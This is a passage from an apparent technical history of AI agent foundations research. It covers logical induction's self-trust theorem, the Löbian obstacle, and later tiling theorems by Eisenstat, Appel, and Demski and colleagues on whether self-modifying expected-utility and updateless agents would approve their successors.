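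The commenter later withdrew part of the criticism. The 2013 draft had claimed only that Löb's theorem seems, on a naive view, to present an obstacle. The commenter now thought it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, but still did not understand the proposed alternative and asked whether the author had published the more formal version promised earlier.

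## Logical induction and its theorem of self-trust, 2016 to 2017

The 2013 theorem came without an algorithm because it required the reasoner to be certain of every theorem of T, which no computer program can manage. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, all at MIRI, dropped this requirement in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their reasoner, called a logical inductor, is a program that revises its probabilities every day and only has to get theorems right eventually. It also assigns probabilities to claims about the probabilities it will assign on later days, and they proved that it learns to defer to those later probabilities.

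### A market in mathematical sentences

A theorem prover works through the consequences of a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and publishes a longer list of theorems every day. By day n, for example, it might have published everything T proves in n characters or fewer. Meanwhile, the logical inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence, including those the prover hasn't reached. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 per cent.

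The inductor has to trade at these prices with many traders. Each trader is a program that uses all the prices so far to compute how many shares to buy or sell. Its computing time on day n may grow with n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The paper calls such traders efficient.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share every day. After the prover published the sentence, each share would bring a sure gain of 50 cents. The trader's profits would grow without limit, although it had risked only what it spent before publication. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains have no limit. Gains and losses count as possible if the theorems published so far don't rule them out. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

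A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose T proves that at least one of two sentences is true but doesn't settle either, and that shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and they are worth at least $10 once the prover has published the "or" statement.

Philosophers have long defended the laws of probability with a similar argument. Anyone who breaks these laws can be caught by a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a reasoner with limited computing power cannot avoid every Dutch book, because a bookmaker can win by knowing one theorem that the reasoner has not yet proved. The new criterion requires protection only against bookmakers whose strategies an efficient program can carry out.

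This weaker requirement still forces the inductor to learn patterns. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, even though T can't prove this in general. T can prove it for any particular input by running the program, but this takes longer and longer as the inputs grow. If the inductor kept pricing the claim about input n below 99 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share, wait for the prover to confirm the claim, collect $1 and start again. So from some day on, the inductor must price the claim about input n near $1 on day n, perhaps long before the prover confirms it. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove. Where traders can't find any useful pattern, the inductor learns the overall frequency. For example, it gives a probability of about 10 per cent that a very distant digit of pi is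 7, if such digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

An agent needs this ability to reason about a successor's code that it has no time to run.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The traders respond to today's prices, so the algorithm has to account for their responses when it sets those prices. This can be impossible if a small change in price can abruptly change what a trader does. Suppose a trader buys the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents, and sells it otherwise. At any price, this trader either buys a share that will pay $1 or sells one that will pay nothing.

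The paper therefore requires every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. As the price rises towards 50 cents, the trader has to buy less and less, and at some point it neither buys nor sells. Continuity serves the same purpose here as the strict inequalities did in 2013.

1. List all the efficient traders. A program can do this by going through every pair of a program and a time limit, and stopping any program that exceeds its limit.

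2. Give the traders budgets. Each trader appears on the list many times, with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.

3. Combine all the orders into those of one large trader, the "trading firm". Traders further down the list and those with larger budgets get smaller weights, which keeps the firm's total losses bounded. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too, because that trader's unlimited profits would eventually exceed everyone else's losses.

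4. Look for prices at which the firm can't profit. The firm trades only finitely many sentences on any one day. For any proposed prices, raise each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, without going above $1 or below $0. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, there are prices that this procedure leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make money.

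5. Search through fractions until some are close enough to those prices. On day 1 the firm may gain at most 50 cents, on day 2 at most 25 cents, and so on. Its total gains can never exceed $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The algorithm handles finitely many sentences each day and accepts approximate answers, whereas the 2013 proof dealt with all sentences at once. A computer can therefore find these answers by trial and error.

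### What the inductor learns about itself and its theory

The inductor is a program, so sentences in the language of T can describe it exactly. For example, "The price of φ on day 1,000 is above 70 cents" is a statement about the output of a calculation, and T can prove or refute it by working through the calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem about introspection for any sequence of sentences, one per day, that an efficient program can write down. If the inductor's probability for the nth sentence on day n lies clearly between a and b, the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that it does. If that probability lies clearly outside this range, the inductor gives the claim a probability close to 0. Both the margin that counts as "clearly" and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero as the days pass. An inductor thus only approaches over time the certainty that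 the 2013 principle gave about every sentence at once.

Logical induction handles liar sentences without infinitesimal numbers. Suppose that the nth sentence is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". As n grows, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n converges to 80 cents. Each price is an ordinary fraction, so it is either below 80 cents or not, and anyone can check afterwards by repeating the calculation. But the price will be so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can reliably profit by guessing which.

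The inductor also learns to trust T for proofs of bounded length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor assigns a probability on day n to the claim that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from T. If T is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n increases. The same is true of other consistent theories, including stronger ones, so an inductor based on Peano arithmetic can come to trust set theory for proofs of any such length.

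"Logical Induction" points out that this is not impressive by itself, because a program could simply assume that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction. But an inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists such theories, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

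The inductor never becomes certain that T is consistent for proofs of every length. Suppose the price of "T is inconsistent" fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but it would accumulate shares without limit. By Gödel's theorem, T can't prove its own consistency, so the prover would never rule out that each share was worth $1. The trader would exploit the market, so the price has to stay above some fixed positive amount.

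A user who is sure that T is consistent can condition all the inductor's probabilities on this assumption. The result is a logical inductor for the stronger theory "T, and T is consistent". But that theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the same doubt arises about the stronger theory.

### Trust in later probabilities

In the limit, the inductor's current probability for a sentence also equals its current expectation of the probability it will assign on a later day. That day can be tomorrow or far in the future, such as day 2ⁿ seen from day n.

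Trust requires more than agreement on average. The self-trust theorem rules out the case where an inductor expects its later probability for φ to be either 0.6 or 0.8 but gives φ a probability of 0.7 in both cases, treating the later change as noise.

To state it, choose a threshold p and define a number H that shows whether the later probability of φ exceeds p. H is 0 if the later probability is at most p, and 1 if it exceeds p by more than some small margin. Within the margin, H rises steadily from 0 to 1. Count φ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let E be the inductor's expected value today. Then:

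- E(φ × H) ≥ p × E(H), apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass.

The left side is roughly today's probability that φ is true and that its later probability exceeds p. The right side is p times today's probability that its later probability exceeds p.

Let p be 0.9, and let φ be a claim about what a long program will output. Suppose the inductor assigns a 20 per cent chance to its later probability for φ being 0.95 and an 80 per cent chance to its being 0.05. Its probability for φ today is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.23. With a margin of 0.01, H is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so E(H) is 0.2. The theorem implies that E(φ × H) is at least 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. This means the inductor assigns at least an 18 per cent chance to φ being true and its later being confident of φ. Since it assigns a 20 per cent chance to becoming confident, it considers φ at least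 90 per cent likely if that happens, even though it doubts φ today.

The inductor can trust its later conclusion without predicting it. The later day can be so far away that today's inductor couldn't carry out that day's calculations. In this respect, the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle, unlike Christiano's P and the reflective oracles.

The error term matters when the inductor assigns a low probability to becoming confident. In the example, an error of 0.002 would reduce the guarantee from 90 per cent to 89 per cent. But if E(H) were only 0.002, the same error would leave no guarantee.

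H has to rise gradually because of liar sentences. Let φ be "my later probability for this sentence is below 0.9". As in the earlier example, the later probability will be extremely close to 0.9, and today's probability is also about 0.9. The inductor therefore gives about a 10 per cent chance that φ is false, which means that its later probability is 0.9 or more. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require the inductor to give at least a 9 per cent chance to "φ is true and its later probability is 0.9 or more", a statement that contradicts itself. If H instead rises gradually over one percentage point, it is almost 0 when the later probability is only just above 0.9, so both sides of the inequality are almost 0. The inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still expect them to be wrong sometimes about a liar sentence.

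### How this avoids Löb's theorem

Armstrong's 2013 counterexample to a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem also works for logical inductors, which a computer can actually run.

The probability the inductor gives 0 = 1 falls to zero, and from some day on T can prove, by running the program, that each day's probability is below 0.9. The inductor therefore becomes almost certain of the conditional "if I later give 0 = 1 a probability above 0.9, then 0 = 1", without becoming any more confident that 0 = 1.

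None of this changes what T can prove. If T does not prove a sentence S, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove "if T proves S, then S". An inductor's probability for an unprovable sentence always settles below 1, so its probability for this conditional does too. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore faces the same obstacle as before, even with a logical inductor. The inductor helps only an agent that acts on probabilities. Such an agent can go from "I will later be confident of S" to "S is probably true", which is a different step from the one Löb's theorem blocks.

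The proof of the self-trust theorem also assumes that T is consistent. T can't prove its own consistency, so the inductor can't use the same proof to become certain that it will always trust itself in this way. It still defers to its later probabilities in each sequence of cases, but the general guarantee comes from mathematicians reasoning about it from outside.

### What an agent would still need

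The theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the program would still satisfy the logical induction criterion. The same is true of any finite number of days, so an agent that has to choose a successor this week can't tell from the criterion whether its inductor is reliable yet.

There is no general formula for how long to wait for a theorem's price to approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a program could calculate deadlines by which a theorem's price must have passed 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on, it could also decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. It would search for a proof while checking the sentence's price against the deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1 and eventually misses a deadline. But no program can decide this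 for every sentence of a theory such as Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

The theorem also covers only later probabilities from the same program. The inductor would have to learn to trust a successor with a different design from its record. "Logical Induction" compares this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who announced results without proofs. In the comparison, Hardy starts to believe new results after checking enough of the earlier ones. Similarly, if an efficient program can write down a successor's announcements and all of them are theorems of T, the inductor learns to believe them before the prover confirms them. This would not be enough for a parent that has to approve a new design before the design has a record.

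An even larger gap is that the theorem doesn't cover actions. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to let its later self drive a lorry across a bridge. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −1,000 if it collapses, while staying put is worth 0. The later self will cross whenever it is more than 90 per cent sure that the bridge will hold.

Suppose the later self becomes 95 per cent sure that the bridge will hold. The present agent trusts this figure completely, so it values the crossing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40.5. It wants to stop its later self even though they agree on how likely the bridge is to hold. Crossing is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 99 per cent.

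Even if the later self follows a better rule, such as always choosing the action with the highest expected value, the two selves can still disagree. The following example is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver is stranded in the desert, and a passer-by who judges people well will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him 100 on arrival. The ride is worth 1,000 to her. Once she is in town, paying brings her nothing, so a later self that maximises expected value from then on would keep the money. The passer-by foresees this and drives away. The present driver therefore wants her later self to pay, although they have the same goals and agree on every probability.

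Using the inductor to calculate expected values raises another problem, because an agent has to consider what would happen if it took actions that it won't take. If the agent is a program, this can mean reasoning about something that T refutes. The paper defines conditional probability so that every sentence has probability 1 given a condition with probability 0. If the inductor gave some action probability 0, it would be certain, given that action, both that the bridge holds and that it collapses. A reader of the 2013 theorem had found similar trouble with actions that the agent was certain it wouldn't take. Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner to give sensible answers about impossible suppositions, but say it is unclear how far their method does this.

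Finally, the algorithm is far too slow to use, because each day it has to run a growing collection of traders and then search through possible prices by brute force.

### What the authors claimed

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that they or earlier researchers had wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They showed that a logical inductor has 12 of them, including self-trust, though often only in the limit. When designing the algorithm, they set out to meet only two of the 12, that a computer can run it and that nobody can efficiently exploit it. The other ten followed, which they took as evidence that their criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic.

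Their algorithm definitely lacks three of the properties. It doesn't become certain of every true generalisation, which Sawin and Demski had shown no reasoner of this kind can do. It doesn't run efficiently, and it can't focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. They also left open how much running speed an inductor must give up to converge sooner.

They described the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, and compared it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no computer can run but that resembles some useful machine learning techniques. They hoped logical induction would provide a similar ideal for reasoning about programs, and called it a first step towards models of rational agents that reason about themselves with limited computing power. They wrote that its self-trust was subtle enough to need its own paper.

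Some shorter presentations were more emphatic. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) wrote in the abstract of a conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". In the slides *Logical Induction*, coauthor Critch listed self-trust among the things that had turned out more feasible than one might think. Both descriptions are reasonable for a theorem about long-run beliefs, but readers could easily conclude that an agent can already rely on this trust when it builds a successor.

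### Mathematicians and the problem of analogy

Within days of the paper's release, Yuan (2016) explained it in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the group blog The n-Category Café. He was excited about the ideas and hoped they would get more attention from mathematicians, perhaps because they could help explain the informal probabilistic arguments that people make for and against conjectures. He thought one of the more remarkable results was that a logical inductor can reason about itself and eventually have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

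In the comments, the philosopher David Corfield objected that the method seemed to explain little about how mathematicians come to believe a conjecture. They rely heavily on analogy and on a sense that two problems have something in common. For example, experts became more confident in the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, after William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture and found evidence for other parts of that conjecture. Corfield pointed out that the inductor can't concentrate on a chosen claim, and thought this left out one of the most interesting parts of the subject.

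The mathematician Mike Shulman wondered whether every such method would share this limitation. If so, there might be no way to tell in advance which mathematical statements are relevant to each other, a result he would have found very interesting. He also asked whether the algorithm could detect analogies.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that in a sense it could. If an efficient program writes down two sequences of hard sentences, and corresponding sentences are usually both true or both false, the inductor will learn to give each pair similar probabilities, unless it finds a better way to predict them. Shulman thought this interesting but doubted that many real analogies take this form. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if an efficient program could imitate mathematicians' creative leaps, a trader could use it, and the inductor would have to become at least as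 accurate.

Yuan thought that how human mathematicians use analogy was probably a question for cognitive science, while the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power should reason. This is a fair defence of the paper's aim, but Corfield's point about concentrating on a chosen claim also matters for self-modification. An agent about to build a successor needs to have good beliefs about that successor's code by the time it decides, and a guarantee that it would eventually notice every relevant pattern doesn't ensure that it will.

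### The review behind the 2017 grant

When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it had been unable to find an outside expert in machine learning who was enthusiastic about the institute's technical work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years and cited a "very positive review" of logical induction by such an expert as one of the two main reasons. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation among machine-learning researchers, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also considered the reviewer outstanding.

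The other main reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of the institute's approach. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described the grant as by far the largest contribution the institute had received.

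Like most of its technical advisers, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research overall. But it now saw a much stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other research on AI safety. It added that it would not normally make such a large grant based on one favourable review.

The review is good evidence that a respected outsider thought highly of the work, but much weaker evidence about the Löbian obstacle. Open Philanthropy's announcement did not name the reviewer, quote the review or mention self-trust. The reviewer may have been impressed mainly by how the algorithm learns mathematical patterns.

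## Attempts to turn trust in beliefs into approval of successors, 2018 to 2026

A logical inductor learns to trust its own later probabilities, but an agent that might modify itself also has to judge what its later self will do with them. From 2018 onwards, several researchers tried to prove that an agent that maximises expected utility would see no benefit in changing how it makes decisions.

This is a different standard from the one in Yudkowsky's 2013 draft, where the parent had to prove that everything its child would do was safe. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to compare its options. Suppose that tomorrow an agent will choose between two actions, X and Y. One is worth 10 and the other nothing, and today the agent can't tell which is which. If it modifies itself now so that it is forced to take X, or forced to take Y, it gets 5 on average. If it leaves the choice open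 and its later self has a 60 per cent chance of picking correctly, it gets 6 on average. The agent therefore leaves itself alone, without a proof that its later reasoning is sound and despite a 40 per cent chance that it will choose wrongly.

Trust in later beliefs helps the agent estimate this chance. Suppose it expects that by tomorrow it will be either 90 per cent sure of X or 90 per cent sure of Y. If it trusts those later probabilities, it expects a 90 per cent chance of picking correctly, so leaving the choice open is worth 9.

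The example is easy because there is only one later choice, the payoffs are known, and nothing in the world reacts to how the agent reasons. A general theorem can't assume any of these conditions.

### Trust for a fixed number of turns

Sam Eisenstat found a positive result for agents based on logical induction. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, wrote it up in 2018 along with a long list of obstacles to extending it.

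Eisenstat's agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, forever, and a known formula assigns a utility to the whole sequence. On each turn, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each choice and takes the one with the higher estimate. Later choices matter less and less, so the difference in utility between the two choices shrinks towards zero. Eisenstat scales this difference back up, because otherwise every way of choosing would eventually look equally good and the result would be trivial.

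The agent could instead hand its next few turns to a rival program that chooses by some efficient calculation. Eisenstat showed that for any fixed number of turns, such as ten, the agent expects its own choices to do at least as well as the rival's, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time.

The proof adds one turn at a time. On a single turn, the agent takes whichever choice looks best to it, so the rival's choice can't look better. If the rival has already made one choice, the agent would still rate its own next choice at least as highly as the rival's. In the long run, a logical inductor defers to its later expectations, so even before the rival's first choice, the agent prefers to take back control after that turn. The same reasoning covers each further turn.

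For this to work, the agent must value "I do whatever I choose to do" as highly as the particular choice it makes, even when it imagines that a rival made its last few choices.

The result holds only if the rival chooses without looking at its surroundings or at the inductor's prices, because the agent must be able to work out the rival's choices for itself. This excludes almost any successor worth building. The number of turns also has to stay fixed. The agent's estimates have to be good for every possible history, and there are 1,024 histories for ten turns and more than a million for 20. Appel compared the agent with someone who could reach a distant island by swimming steadily but stays on the shore because they don't fully trust themselves to keep swimming at every stroke.

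Finally, the utility depends only on what the agent does, so the model can't describe anyone who predicts the agent, such as the passer-by who decides whether to drive the stranded driver to town. In 2024, Demski still called Eisenstat's theorem a "limited tiling result" in *Seeking Collaborators*.

### Copying a rival's next move

Appel's own attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, avoids long sequences by looking only one step ahead. On each turn, the agent chooses an action and also the program that will choose on the next turn. Appel wanted to show that an expected-utility maximiser always hands over to another maximiser. The argument has four assumptions:

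1. "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the particular action that the agent takes. This can fail when an agent plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor and always loses. If the agent considers only what its actions cause, it may value heads and tails at 0.5 each, because the side it didn't pick would have won. But it values "I pick a side" at 0. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the predictor values all three at 0, as the assumption requires.

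2. The environment is fair. Learning that a maximiser took some action, and not another kind of program, is not bad news about what the action will achieve.

3. The later maximiser can work out the rival program's next move and copy it. Appel imagined an environment that rewards a "hamster dance". An agent that isn't sure of the steps might want to turn itself into a program that knows them. If it can calculate that program's next step, it can take the step itself and remain a maximiser.

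4. The agent trusts its later estimates, including those that depend on a supposition, as long as its later self will know whether the supposition is true.

If an agent trusts its later estimates, no rival program can look strictly better to it than a maximiser as the next one to take over. By the next turn, a maximiser would know what the rival was about to do, and could make the same move and pass control to the same program the rival would have chosen. It would do something else only if that looked at least as good. By fairness, the move is worth the same whichever program makes it. Because the agent trusts those later estimates, it must already expect the maximiser to do at least as well as the rival. If the agent also settles ties in favour of maximisers, every successor in the line will be a maximiser.

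The present agent doesn't have to predict either program's next move, which is progress towards satisfying the Vingean principle. But the later maximiser has to calculate the rival's move, so the theorem doesn't cover a rival whose move takes more computation than the maximiser can reproduce.

Appel considered the proof unsatisfactory, mainly because it needs exact equalities and a logical inductor provides only approximate ones. The proof also fails if the agent explores by occasionally trying an action that doesn't look best, but without exploration the agent has no good way to estimate the value of actions it never takes. Appel didn't know how such an agent would handle the procrastination paradox or the stranded driver's choice.

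A commenter objected that logical inductors don't satisfy the fourth assumption, because they never become certain of some true sentences that T can't prove. Appel replied that the argument needs the assumption only for facts that the later agent will have settled, such as which action it took. Later in the discussion, Appel became less confident about this kind of trust and promised to work out where it went wrong.

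### Why later work turned to updateless agents

The stranded driver has a good reason to modify herself if her later self will keep the money. A theorem can show that she should not modify herself only if it rules out such cases by assumption or gives her a different decision rule, such as updateless decision theory. An updateless driver picks the response that her earlier beliefs favour, so she still pays once she reaches town and doesn't need to bind herself in advance.

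Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009, partly to remove such conflicts between earlier and later selves. According to Demski and colleagues, nobody had published a tiling theorem for it before their March 2025 paper. They set out to supply the positive result missing from Armstrong's argument, and described their theorems as mathematical sketches.

In this model, a policy lists one response for each observation the agent might make. A self-modifying action forces the agent to give a particular response to another observation. Every such action has a harmless look-alike. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so in a way that no observer could distinguish from the real action.

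UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and picks the best, while UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, without knowing exactly what it will do in other situations.

### Two easy theorems

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs only one assumption, Policy Fairness. Under this assumption, two policies that lead to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, even if only one of them involves self-modification. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is one without it that behaves the same way. The two are equally good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers the one with self-modification.

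Demski and colleagues didn't find this very satisfying. An agent that fixes all its responses in one calculation never has to trust a later decision, and no realistic agent could do such a calculation.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then has to choose again. It knows when it is choosing for the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and that of pressing green is only $2. It may therefore press red both times, although pressing green both times would have paid twice as much. Such an agent would gain by changing itself into one that uses UDT 1.1.

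The second theorem rules out such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Policy Fairness implies that some policy without self-modification is as good as the agent's own. Each of that policy's responses therefore looks at least as good as the agent's, so the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

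The agent trusts itself here because the theorem assumes its decisions are well coordinated. Demski and colleagues called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and looked for a proof in which the agent has to reason about how it makes decisions.

### The third theorem

Their third theorem also concerns UDT 1.0, in a case where the agent has observed o and might later observe o′. V(a) is the expected utility, according to the agent's prior, of responding to o with action a, and V′(b) is that of responding to o′ with action b. V(a, b) is the expected utility of doing both.

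Let m be a self-modifying action that the agent could take now, m̂ its harmless look-alike, and c the later action that m forces. The variable a ranges over the ordinary actions available now (those that don't modify the agent), and b ranges over all later actions.

The agent can also refer to a later action by describing the calculation that selects it, without knowing the result. The proof uses two of these descriptions:

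- L is "the later action b with the highest V′(b)", which is what UDT 1.0 chooses when it considers the later response separately.
- J is "the later action b with the highest V(a, b) when combined with the best a", which is the later half of the best joint plan.

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. Limited Self-Modification. Each self-modifying action forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and the forced response can't be another self-modification.

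2. Fine-Grained Fairness: V(m) = V(m̂, c). Forcing c is worth the same as pretending to force it and then doing c anyway.

3. Faith in Joint Argmax: max over a of V(a, J) ≥ max over a and b of V(a, b). "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The agent must value "I will do whatever the joint calculation selects" at least as highly as the best particular plan it can name.

4. Action Coordination: L = J with probability 1. The agent is certain that the later action that looks best separately also belongs to the best joint plan. An agent stuck on the red button violates this.

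5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that its later response will be L. It knows the rule it will follow but doesn't have to know which action the rule selects.

The proof compares m with the best ordinary action:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, V(m) = V(m̂, c).
2. The look-alike m̂ is itself an ordinary action, so V(m̂, c) is at most the highest V(a, c).
3. The forced action c is one of the possible later actions, so this is at most the highest V(a, b).
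4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is at most the highest V(a, J).
5. By Action Coordination, we can replace J with L.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do L. Mentioning L adds nothing, and the highest V(a, L) is simply the highest V(a).

So V(m) is at most the highest V(a), and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It concludes this from facts about its own decision rule, without predicting its later action. Of these results, this one comes closest to directly solving the original problem for an agent that uses probabilities. But the agent could still be indifferent between m and the best ordinary action, because the theorem allows them to be equal in value.

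### What the third theorem leaves to be explained

Most of the trust comes from an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose the agent values a later action X at 9 and Y at 2, but is only 80 per cent sure that its later calculation will select X. If the selection gives it no new information about the two actions, leaving the choice open is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2, or 7.6, so the agent would rather force X now. If its later self would select Y only after discovering that Y was better, leaving the choice open might be worth more than 9. The assumption requires the agent to expect at least 9 from leaving the choice open, but provides no way for it to justify that expectation.

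Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but its estimate of that action's value must be at least as high as it would be if the agent could predict the action. They considered this requirement almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggested using the 2013 framework of Christiano and his colleagues to handle this self-reference without contradiction. This could make the argument more rigorous, but no computer could run the resulting agent.

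Limited Self-Modification is a further restriction because it covers only an agent that binds itself to one future response. An agent that builds a successor with a new design may change its responses to infinitely many observations. Demski and colleagues expected that future work could relax the restriction considerably, but not completely for agents that learn. An agent that changes itself permanently never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences.

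Fairness is also a stronger assumption than it may seem. It fails if somebody punishes agents for the programming language they use, but it can also fail when nobody inspects the agent's code. Suppose a programmer decides today that an AI will cooperate with strangers, and a thousand years later another AI, using a far larger computer, makes the same decision for itself. The programmer's decision may be good evidence about what other programmers do, and the later AI's about what other advanced AIs do. If the outcome depends on the strangers' choices, an updateless agent might value the two decisions differently, even though both lead to the same behaviour.

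### An updateless agent that is still calculating

UDT relies on the agent's prior, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that always followed those prices would still be acting on them long after it had learned better.

Demski and colleagues used a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to describe the behaviour they wanted instead. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before the toss, so it pays even after seeing heads.

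Now suppose that the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the coin lands tails, the predictor might consider what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. The agent should then learn from them and pay only if it thinks the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead considers every set of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and always pay. An agent using UDT therefore learns from evidence unless it sees a reason not to. Demski and colleagues wanted an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way.

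Demski and Martín Soto had worked on this problem in 2023 by adding conditions to logical induction. These conditions were enough to define a version of UDT, but Demski and his 2025 co-authors judged that version "not a very good one", and it led to no tiling theorem.

One difficulty is that an agent that only thinks makes no observations in the usual sense. A natural substitute is to treat each new list of its probabilities as an observation. But a sentence describing tomorrow's whole list is far longer than any sentence a logical inductor assigns a probability to today, so the agent has no meaningful probability for it.

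Eisenstat proposed a solution in unpublished work on what he called Bayesian logical induction. It keeps an inductor's ordinary prices, apart from slight rounding, and adds probabilities for these very long sentences, which must be consistent with today's prices. Suppose today's price for φ is 0.6 and there are two possible lists for tomorrow, one pricing φ at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. The agent must consider the lists equally likely, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. When it learns tomorrow which list is correct, it changes its mind by an ordinary Bayesian update.

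These rules alone don't make the new probabilities sensible. An agent could satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's, and every actual change would then be an event to which it had given probability 0. UDT also has to estimate what would follow from each action. Demski and colleagues conjectured that two more conditions would help:

- The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values.
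- An agent that believes a general rule should believe each instance of it to the same degree, even when the instance is a very long sentence. Soto proposed this condition.

They had no proof that this would be enough. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski still argued for UDT but described its need for a prior as a real drawback. Someone has to say where the prior comes from and which mathematical truths it should already contain.

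### A note on tiling without omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a note from 2026, tries to extend the third theorem to agents that don't know all the consequences of what they know. The note is unsigned and mentions no outside check, so it deserves less weight than a paper by researchers with a record in the field. Some of its steps are simple enough to check directly, though.

The easiest of these steps allows Faith in Joint Argmax to fail by up to some amount ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the agent may then prefer to modify itself, but only by a margin of at most ε.

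The note then tries to show that this error shrinks as the agent learns. It uses an earlier design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer in which an agent tests hypotheses about which action to take and how much reward it will bring. The agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly. If it learns the value of each combination of a present and a later action, its average error across rounds approaches zero.

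Extending this result to the rest of the note's proof requires further conditions. In one version, the agent's chosen present action must also be the best one for every possible later action. This version guarantees tiling only in situations where that condition holds, which may not include the best situation for the agent.

The proof of this version appears to have a gap. It bounds the agent's doubts given an event only if that event has positive probability, but it then uses the bound for every ordinary action. Because the proof also assumes that the agent is certain of its choice, every other action has probability 0 and the bound doesn't apply. Appel encountered much the same problem in 2018 with actions that an agent never takes.

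The other version avoids this step by making the agent explore. It tries every combination of actions infinitely often but explores in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. Exploration had broken Appel's proof, which needed exact maximisation, but it does no harm here because the guarantee concerns only an average. The agent can also learn what a modification is worth without modifying itself. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, it can try the harmless look-alike, follow it with the action that the modification would have forced, and see how well this goes.

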